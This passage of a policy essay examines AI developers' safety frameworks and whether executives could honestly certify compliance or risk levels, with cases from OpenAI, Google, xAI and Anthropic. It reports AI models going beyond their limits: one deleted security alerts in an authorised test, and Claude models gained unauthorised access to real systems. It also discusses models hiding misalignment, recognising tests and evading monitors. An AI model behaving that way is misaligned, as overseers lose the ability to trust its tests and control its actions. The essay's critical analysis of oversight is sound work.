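GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the release, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but couldn't rule it out. The model had exceeded the company's limits on all three of its hacking evaluations. In one, it solved 80% of the scenarios on a set of simulated networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. During testing it also found a key in a log, used the key to delete the security alerts it had set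 off, and finished the attack. Its testers had told it to attack, so this isn't evidence of misalignment, but safeguards against misalignment would have to work against a model with that kind of skill.

The system card's introduction announced that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards". A later note disclosed that the company didn't think the misalignment safeguards were among them. OpenAI had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and gave its intended meaning, which was that these safeguards are

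> "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy"

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it also had no robust test and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, though not in real time, and conceded that this monitoring wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

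### The case for each reading

There is a respectable argument for OpenAI's reading. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's column about risks, which describes two risks from a model that is High in cybersecurity. The first is a larger volume of cyberattacks. The second arises if the model also has long-range autonomy, since it could then bypass OpenAI's controls and stop the company from tracking other dangers. The heading of the next column calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so a reader could match the misalignment safeguards to the second risk and conclude that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need them.

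The framework's text supports the critics more than the company. The line about misalignment already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and the framework could easily have added autonomy as another. The framework also lists ways to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, including showing that it is "not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". Low autonomy is therefore an argument to make in the safeguards report, and it would be odd if it also excused the company from writing one.

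Another passage calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model is High or Critical in any of the main categories. This helps the critics less than it seems to, because the passage is in a list of "potential" responses to long-range autonomy, and OpenAI can argue that it applies only to models with that capability. Read literally, it would also have applied to earlier GPT-5 models, which OpenAI treated as High in biology.

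At least one outsider had read the framework much as the critics did, long before anyone had a stake in how it was read. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, called cybersecurity "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". This was a passing remark, so it may not reflect any thought about autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because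 SB 53 requires so little.

OpenAI answered that the model had completed its full testing and governance process. It said that the proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The company said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

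The evidence about autonomy was mixed. The system card described "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress on hard problems over tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reported in its *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages".

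OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It couldn't rule out that the model was High in hacking, so it cautiously treated the model as High, which the blog post *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex is also good at coding* praised as correct. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, yet it treated a lack of evidence for that capability as enough. This inconsistency is a fair criticism of OpenAI's caution, but it doesn't establish what the framework required.

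### Would specimen A have been false?

If OpenAI's chief executive had signed specimen A on the day of the release, it wouldn't have been false even if the Midas Project's complaint was correct. Specimen A covers evaluations and their results, while the complaint was about safeguards. The framework also doesn't prescribe a test for long-range autonomy.

Some details that drew little attention would have been more useful to a prosecutor. Irregular tested a "near-final" version of the model, which may not have been the version customers got. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because of technical problems. Neither fact clearly breaches the framework, which doesn't mention that benchmark and commits OpenAI to outside testing only in some circumstances. But the framework also lets OpenAI summarise or redact its results, so a careful lawyer would have changed the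 clause in specimen A that claims the company published all of them.

To cover the February complaint, the certificate would need another sentence, such as "We applied every safeguard our published framework requires." This is still a process attestation. It would have been false if the critics were right about the framework, but it is unclear whether a prosecutor could have proved that.

The closest precedent is *United States v. Harra*, a 2021 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Executives of Wilmington Trust, a Delaware bank, had reported how many of its loans were past due. They left out loans whose final repayment date had passed if the borrowers were still paying interest and the bank was arranging an extension. A jury convicted four executives, but the Third Circuit threw out their convictions for false statements because the reporting rules were ambiguous. It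 held that in such a case the government must prove either that its reading of the rule is the only reasonable one or that the statement was also false under the defendant's reasonable reading.

That would probably defeat a prosecution here. The critics' reading seems better, but OpenAI's is hard to call unreasonable when the framework mentions long-range autonomy in the neighbouring column. To show that the sentence was false even on OpenAI's reading, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model had long-range autonomy. A jury could hardly be sure of that, because there is no agreed test and the evidence conflicts. On OpenAI's reading, the truth of a statement about process therefore depends on a judgement about what the model can do, which raises much of the same difficulty as specimen B.

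A prosecutor could try to distinguish *Harra* because OpenAI wrote its framework itself, while the Wilmington executives were interpreting regulators' rules. It seems unfair to punish someone for misreading another person's unclear instructions. A court might be less sympathetic to a company that benefits from its own bad drafting, although criminal courts usually resolve doubts in the defendant's favour. Federal courts in California also aren't bound by the Third Circuit.

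*Harra* is about whether a statement is false. The US Supreme Court addressed a separate question, what the speaker believed, in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of overcharging government health programmes by reporting their full retail prices as their "usual and customary" prices, when many customers paid less. The chains argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that a reasonable company could have read it their way. The Court unanimously held that, under the False Claims Act, the chains' knowledge depended on what they had actually believed when they submitted the claims. A reading their lawyers thought of later couldn't protect them if they had believed at the time the claims were false.

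Suppose the chief executive had emailed in January, "The framework says we need the misalignment safeguards and we don't have them. Find me another reading." Under *SuperValu*, that email would be strong evidence of knowledge. Under *Harra*, the executive might still escape a false-statement conviction, because a statement that is true on a reasonable reading can't be proved false, even if the speaker believed it was false. A civil case would be easier, since a judge could decide what the framework meant and then consider the email. But the False Claims Act would help only if the government had bought the model.

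There is no sign that such an email exists, and OpenAI published its interpretation on the day it released the model, which makes it harder to argue that the company intended to deceive. But the published interpretation would have hurt an executive who signed the extra sentence without qualification that day, because it showed that the company knew its framework could be read the other way. The honest course would have been to state the interpretation in the certificate: "We did not apply the misalignment safeguards, because we read the framework as requiring them only for models with long-range autonomy." An executive could have signed that in good conscience, and the Attorney General would have known what to investigate.

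In the system card, OpenAI described the autonomy condition as the framework's "intended meaning", which is a claim about what its writers meant in 2025. That claim is easier to check than the meaning of the framework itself, because the writers' drafts and messages might show whether it is true. If they showed that the writers had wanted the safeguards for every model that was High in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have made a false statement of fact, and SB 53's rule on false or misleading statements might apply however ambiguous the framework was.

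### A second framework and a break-in

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In February, Nolan had reported that the commitments in the Preparedness Framework were legally binding. By July, Nolan (2026) was calling that framework voluntary in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*.

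The newer document sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, according to how autonomous and deceptive the model is. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations without attaching particular safeguards to any tier, and says it won't deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk unless further measures reduce that risk enough. If the February dispute arose again, OpenAI could argue that the disputed line was no longer part of its legal framework. "Our published framework" in specimen A would also be ambiguous, since OpenAI has published two. A certificate should give the document's title, version and date.

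The condition OpenAI had relied on soon became less useful to it. In July, OpenAI described an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. Staff had noticed unwanted behaviour that evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. It described this internal use as "limited", though, and the disputed line applies only to "large-scale" internal deployment.

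Later, in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston told Nolan that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked, "so where are the safeguards now?" Several experts thought the models had even reached the Critical threshold, at which the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But Johnston acknowledged another ambiguity, because part of the threshold's definition requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear that the flaws in this attack qualified. OpenAI didn't answer the question about the threshold and said it was conducting a review.

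In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. This position was much stricter than OpenAI's position in February, but it did not settle what the 2025 text had required.

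### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Other companies have also had disputes about their frameworks. Gallagher describes three in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project. The accounts below therefore come from a critic, though the article includes the companies' replies.

Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, on 12 February 2026. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Asked about this, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to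 launch.

A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. This is plausible but not proven, since some of the higher score could have come from giving the older model more time to reason. A certificate's wording would matter a lot here, because "We evaluated Gemini 3 Pro" could be true whichever model customers were using. Specimen A's "the released model" is better, and an exact identifier for the version on Google's servers would be better still, because an investigator could match it to the test logs.

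xAI's framework of August 2025 set a definite limit. The company wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models state things they don't believe. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company's answer was that the limit didn't apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that takes actions by itself, as coding agents do. That seems right, and an exemption that a company announces only after a model fails the test isn't worth much.

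Yet xAI's chief executive could have signed specimen A as far as this test was concerned, because the company ran the evaluation, the score was public, and specimen A doesn't require him to state that anyone acted on the results. A certificate that no released model exceeded a limit in the framework would have been false unless xAI had listed the exemption for coding models. Adding that statement to specimen A would be valuable, and it would be as easy to check as the narrower ban that New York could have kept. It would also give companies more reason to get their scores under the limit. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit, and a certificate wouldn't show whether the model had become more honest or only better at the test.

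Anthropic's case concerns the choice of framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if a model reached certain capabilities before the matching safeguards were ready. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026 Anthropic released a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the commitment to pause.

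Anthropic gave reasons for both steps. When it announced the compliance framework, it said it had endorsed SB 53 because developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks, and it approved of the law's flexibility about how they do so. On the pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had put the company under pressure to declare its models lacked dangerous capabilities.

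A company can reasonably keep its voluntary goals out of a document it can be fined for violating, since otherwise it would have a reason to abandon them. But if the chief executive certifies compliance with that document, readers who know the company for its stricter voluntary policy may think the certificate covers that policy. After the February change, the executive could also have truthfully attested to following the revised policy, which no longer contained the promise many outsiders cared about most. A certificate could reduce both problems by listing every commitment the company had removed or weakened since the previous certificate.

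### Turning a framework into a checklist

In all these disputes, the company interpreted its own framework. An outside reviewer could do this instead, preferably before the release. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) discusses having an independent party assess whether a company is following its framework, as well as the drawbacks, such as cost and the risk of leaking confidential information.

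The reviewer would first split each commitment into questions they can answer with separate pieces of evidence. The line about misalignment safeguards might become six questions.

| Question | Evidence to request | Public evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High in cybersecurity? | The Safety Advisory Group's recorded decision | Yes |
| Was its internal deployment large-scale? | Numbers of users and tasks | Unclear, and the framework gives no figure |
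| Does the duty depend on long-range autonomy? | The framework and its drafts | Disputed |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Proxy tests and the experts' written reasons | OpenAI found none but had no robust test |
| Did a report on misalignment safeguards exist before deployment? | The dated report | Probably not, since OpenAI called its monitoring inadequate for one |
| Did the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk? | Tests of the safeguards | Not established |

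The first and fifth questions are about process, and a reviewer could answer them in an afternoon. The second would be as easy if the framework defined "large-scale", perhaps as more than 100 users. The fourth and sixth require judgements about the model and its safeguards, so two competent reviewers might disagree. OpenAI's framework helps a little with the sixth by requiring a safeguards report to explain how each harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and what the report's limitations are. A reviewer can easily check that the report includes these explanations, but it is harder to check that they are correct.

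An early review would have been most useful on the third question. A reviewer working through the list in January would have had to ask OpenAI what the line meant, and the company could have amended its framework before the release. If OpenAI had refused to settle the point, the reviewer could have reported that the company had not complied on the critics' reading, but had complied on its own reading if its judgement about autonomy was correct. This would have been more informative than a single verdict of "compliant".

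### What different audits could conclude

The reliability of a reviewer's conclusions depends on the access the reviewer had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

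At the lowest level, an auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex could probably have confirmed that the evaluations took place and that the documents OpenAI supplied included no report on misalignment safeguards, but would have had to take the company's word for much of the rest. With more access, an auditor could compare the logs with the published scores, interview the experts who judged the model's autonomy, and measure how widely staff were using it. Only an audit near the top of the scale could justify a statement such as "OpenAI withheld no relevant test", because the auditor would have to rule out hidden evidence. An executive's certificate should therefore state the level of any audit it cites, or readers may mistake a brief look at selected documents for a thorough investigation.

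Even a perfect audit would test only whether a company followed its framework. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework was designed to be easy to satisfy. The article's preferred remedy is for an expert body to write the standards under government supervision, as with American accounting rules. It also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength.

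Ball's objection is a good reason not to write detailed technical tests into a statute, but a weaker reason not to let an independent body interpret the rules that companies have already written. Such a body could decide whether OpenAI's framework required a safeguard against misalignment without knowing which safeguard is best, and it could have published its answer before GPT-5.3-Codex was released.

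## Developers' own statements of how much risk a model poses

The disputes over frameworks were mostly about whether a company had done what it promised. Some developers also publish their own assessments of how dangerous their models are, which is the question behind specimen B. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that it loosened in February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover all Claude models, including those that only Anthropic's staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and is probably the closest published equivalent of specimen B.

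### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's main rating is for "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the danger that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them and so make a later disaster more likely, for example by altering safety research results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated this risk "very low but not negligible". In a later report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model introduced in April, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised the rating to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

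The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The company chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. That caution is to its credit, and an executive could sign the higher rating with a clearer conscience. But outsiders can't recalculate the rating from the argument, because the company adjusted it afterwards.

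"Low" is also vague. In February, Anthropic summarised its ratings for four threats as "low", though they ranged from "very low" for automated research to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 50 and someone who put it at 1 in 5,000 could both call it low, and the outcome would not prove either of them wrong.

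Another problem is that Anthropic and California's SB 53 define "catastrophic risk" differently. Anthropic said in February that it uses the term for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and that it addresses the definitions in laws like SB 53 elsewhere. An accident that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold but might be far too small for Anthropic's. A chief executive who copied "low" from the risk report into a certificate under a law like SB 53 would therefore be making a different claim from the one the researchers argued for.

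Anthropic also assesses both marginal risk, which is what its models add to the danger from other developers' models, and absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If a competitor already sells a model that is just as good at helping poisoners, Anthropic's marginal risk could be very small while the absolute risk is high. A certificate would have to specify which risk the signer means.

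### The argument for the rating

Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include doing deliberately poor work on safety research, planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, copying itself to outside computers, and interfering with decisions in major governments. It then divides the risk according to whether the company already has reason to think the misalignment exists. It further divides unknown misalignment into a "pervasive" kind, which would appear across a wide range of inputs, and a "context-dependent" kind, which appears in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each part, the calculation is:

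> Expected harm = chance of the misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

Eight claims support the conclusion that the total is low.

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A model evades the company's monitors in a realistic trial |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A fault the company already knew about causes serious damage |
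| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Researchers find such a fault in a model already in use |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Researchers find a trigger that makes a model act destructively |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | The monitors miss a serious incident |
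| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | A trial with a deliberately misaligned model defeats them |
| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | Something serious happens by a route not on the list |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Someone plants a hidden behaviour that survives the company's checks |

This is much easier to criticise than a bare statement that the model is safe. However, Anthropic grades the factors in words, which can't be multiplied. If pervasive misalignment would be catastrophic unless the safeguards stopped it, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the safeguards stop it gets a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. A reader who takes them to mean 10% and 50% gets 5%.

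Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, and Anthropic accepts that many of them would fail if it were wrong. Anthropic has seen no sign of pervasive misalignment, but this is reassuring only if a badly misaligned model would have left signs. Its evidence for this is that the models are bad at the skills needed for concealment, such as reasoning without writing it down or disguising their actions. The AI blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this evidence comes from evaluations, where a model that was good at hiding things might also hide that skill.

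Anthropic supports Claim 5 by arguing that a model would have to attempt something harmful many times, that some attempts would happen where the company monitors, and that staff would notice at least one and step in. If a model made ten attempts, each with an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one would be 99.9%. But if the model kept using the same blind spot in the monitoring, the chances would not be independent, and all ten attempts could go unnoticed.

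Anthropic admits four limitations of the argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Mowshowitz also lists several lapses that the company disclosed, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. These admissions make the report more honest, but in admitting the first limitation, Anthropic comes close to conceding that Claim 1 could be false.

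### Who checked it

The title page names no officer, so it's hard to tell who would answer for the rating. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of the report but hadn't done so, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had Mythos 5, one of its own models, review the assessment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The model raised the concern, which Mowshowitz shares, that training may have taught Claude to do well on the company's alignment tests without making it better aligned. The model's review may be useful, but no penalty could deter a model from reviewing carelessly.

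METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of both reports. It has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the support for them. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it found some of the supporting claims weak and based its agreement partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a known incident.

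In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February section on automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about what the model could do, and METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. An executive who had certified the rating in February would have been right, in METR's view, but without adequate grounds. The miscounted answer would have been the easiest part to prosecute because anyone with the survey forms could check it, but it would hardly have been material on its own.

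METR's reviews of the August report differed in how much the reviewers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

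METR had extensive non-public data for its review of the section on automated research. In that section, Anthropic uses a more definite threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to speed it up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought its models hadn't reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Since the two organisations disagreed about the more precise claim, there is some reason to be wary of their agreement that the risk was "low".

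Anthropic's record of incidents was also incomplete. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 past transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a fourth incident, in January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

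When Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February, an early version of the model had already broken into a real system without the company noticing. This weakens any argument that relies on the absence of known incidents, including METR's in March, because nobody had yet looked where the break-in would have shown up. The break-in doesn't make the rating false, because it was far from catastrophic and the model had been given false information about where it was.

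### "Safe to launch" and "acceptable"

Gallagher reports Google's assurance that its Deep Think update was "safe to launch". This was a stronger claim than Anthropic's "low", with much less support. An executive with some doubts could still sign a statement that risk is "low", but not one that a model is "safe". Google's records could show whether the additional evaluations behind its claim took place. The claim itself is harder to check because "safe to launch" might mean that the model passed Google's own criteria, which is a fairly modest statement about process, or that it posed no serious danger, which is how most readers would probably understand it.

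The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes this kind of judgement part of a procedure. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must set criteria in advance for judging whether a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models, is acceptable. They must then apply the criteria to each model, allow a safety margin, and proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. They must also justify this judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office.

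A determination is easier to disprove if its criteria are measurable. Suppose a company decides that a model is unacceptable if it raises novices' success rate at a laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points, and allows a margin of 5 points for error. A trial that finds an increase of 12 points supports release, but an increase of 18 doesn't, because it is within 5 points of the limit. An official can quickly check whether the result meets the criterion, but not whether 20 was a sensible limit. If the criterion is only that the risk mustn't be "severe", the official has little to check. Developers' frameworks often use words like that without measurable conditions.

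The code also requires the company to describe foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Any certificate would be better with such a description. An executive might write, "We consider the risk acceptable, but we would withdraw this conclusion if an outside tester got complete instructions for a nerve agent within ten hours." The judgement would still be an opinion, but the public would know what evidence should change it. A company that ignored such evidence would have trouble claiming good faith.

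### Three million tests and sixty quiet years

When a model passes every safety test, the number of tests limits how low a failure rate the company can claim. Suppose a company wants to claim with 95% confidence that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million attempts. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests would be (1 − 0.000001)^n. The company needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%, which takes about 3 million. By the rule of three, a statistical approximation, n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

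By the same rule, 10,000 tests without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. If malicious users made a million attempts a year, as many as 300 could still succeed. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to support the one-in-a-million claim from 3 million to about 4.7 million. A company can run millions of automated prompts, but it can't recruit 3 million people to try to grow a pathogen with the model's help.

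Waiting to see what happens is even less informative. Imagine that one expert puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%. A year passes without a catastrophe. The first expert had given this outcome a 99.9% chance and the second 95%, so the odds shift towards the first by a factor of 0.999 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Someone who had thought the two experts equally likely to be right would now give the first a 51.3% chance of being right.

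Each year without a catastrophe would multiply the odds by 1.05, so shifting them by 20 to 1 would take about 60 years, and the models would have been replaced long before then. In the three months that can separate two of Anthropic's risk reports, the odds would move by just over 1%. A catastrophe would shift them by 50 to 1 towards the second expert in a single day, but by then the certificate would have failed in its purpose.

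It would be hard to show that either expert had been dishonest, and the evidence would not settle whether 0.1% or 5% was reasonable, because that depends on values as well as frequency. Driverless cars have much less of this problem because ordinary crashes are common enough to count. The nearest equivalent for AI models is a record of near misses, such as unauthorised access during tests, but the number a company records depends on how hard it looks for them.

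### When tests don't resemble real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for prompts that work and then repeat them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a test that allowed one attempt per attacker would make the safeguards look much better than they are. A million slight variations on one harmless prompt would make an even worse test, since they amount to little more than a single trial.

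Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a dangerous model that doesn't recognise a test fails it 90% of the time, and a harmless model always passes. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by ten. If the dangerous model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so that it fails 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. Repeating the test won't help much if the model recognises it every time.

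Anthropic argues that this problem only partly undermines its alignment tests, and it also has some evidence from examining models' internal activity. Mowshowitz replies that the tests matter most for a model with dangerous aims, not for the average model. Such a model would have the most reason to behave differently in tests, so its results would be the least reliable.

In the hacking incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation, so it may have done things it wouldn't have done if it had known the targets were real. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore uncertain evidence too. Two experts could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was willing to commit a crime or was playing its part in an exercise.

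### Can behavioural tests support a safety claim?

In their May position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that better behavioural tests wouldn't solve this, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as one that never had it. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. In their view, behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, or put limits on its bias, but can't show that it has no hidden objectives or that it won't deceive anyone.

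Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws and other governance documents with the access that outside testers usually have. They rate SB 53 among those with the widest gap because they think checking claims about catastrophic capabilities would require access to a model's internals. This seems too hard on SB 53, which requires companies to describe and follow their approach to such risks but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu deliberately set aside what is legally sufficient. Their argument works better against specimen B, whose signer would be vouching for the properties that the tests can't establish.

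Part of Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to look inside the model, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At that false-alarm rate, if only one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Outside testers also rarely have the access needed to run a probe. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap.

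The best reply is that a company can still justify narrower claims, as Seth and Sankarapu concede in their position paper. They accept safety cases (structured arguments like the ones California now requires for driverless cars) as legitimate evidence for claims that have moderate consequences and can be broken into parts. Anthropic's first misalignment safety case worked somewhat like this. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman explains that the team defended a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones, then wrote a couple of pages on how the evidence fitted together for each of nine pathways.

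Some of those small claims can be checked without knowing a model's goals. One example is "The test environment has no connection to the internet," which a network engineer could have shown was false for Anthropic's hacking tests. Another is "Every conversation passes through our bioweapon filters." That would have been false at Anthropic, where contractors had 133 million exchanges with the filters off, according to The Next Web. An executive who certified either statement would have had good reason to have someone check it.

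A safety case can't establish that "the risk is low" from small claims alone. It also needs a judgement that those claims cover everything that matters. Anthropic makes that judgement in Claim 7, which Mowshowitz rejects because preparing for eight threats shows little about how a company would cope with a ninth. An executive could honestly certify the small claims as facts and give the overall rating as an opinion. Under *Omnicare*, the small claims would also be evidence of whether that opinion had a reasonable basis.

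### The pressure to say a model isn't dangerous

Even a careful researcher may find it hard to judge a model fairly when one answer would be very expensive for the developer. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky said Anthropic's original policy, which included a commitment to pause, created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Pausing while competitors kept building could have been commercially devastating.

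Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of this pressure. He was explaining why the company had dropped its commitment to pause, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's drawbacks, but he had no obvious reason to invent a pressure that casts doubt on the company's earlier assessments. Such pressure could affect an assessment without anyone lying. People deciding whether ambiguous test results cross a threshold may ask for more evidence before giving an answer they know would halt the company's main product.

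Developers do admit to possible dangers when they can afford the consequences. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said they couldn't rule out that their new models might help someone make a biological weapon. The companies added stronger safeguards and released the models anyway. The safeguards cost money, but much less than withholding the models would have.

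A law that allowed a release only after the chief executive signed specimen B would recreate the pressure Karnofsky described and concentrate it on one person. The threat of prosecution would counter that pressure only weakly, because a false opinion about risk is so hard to prove. An alternative form like New York's would reduce the pressure if signing "we can't rule this out" led to a manageable duty, such as stronger filters and an outside test within 60 days, instead of an automatic ban on release. An official could still keep the model off the market, as California's DMV can with driverless cars.

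## The state lawsuits against OpenAI over its safety statements

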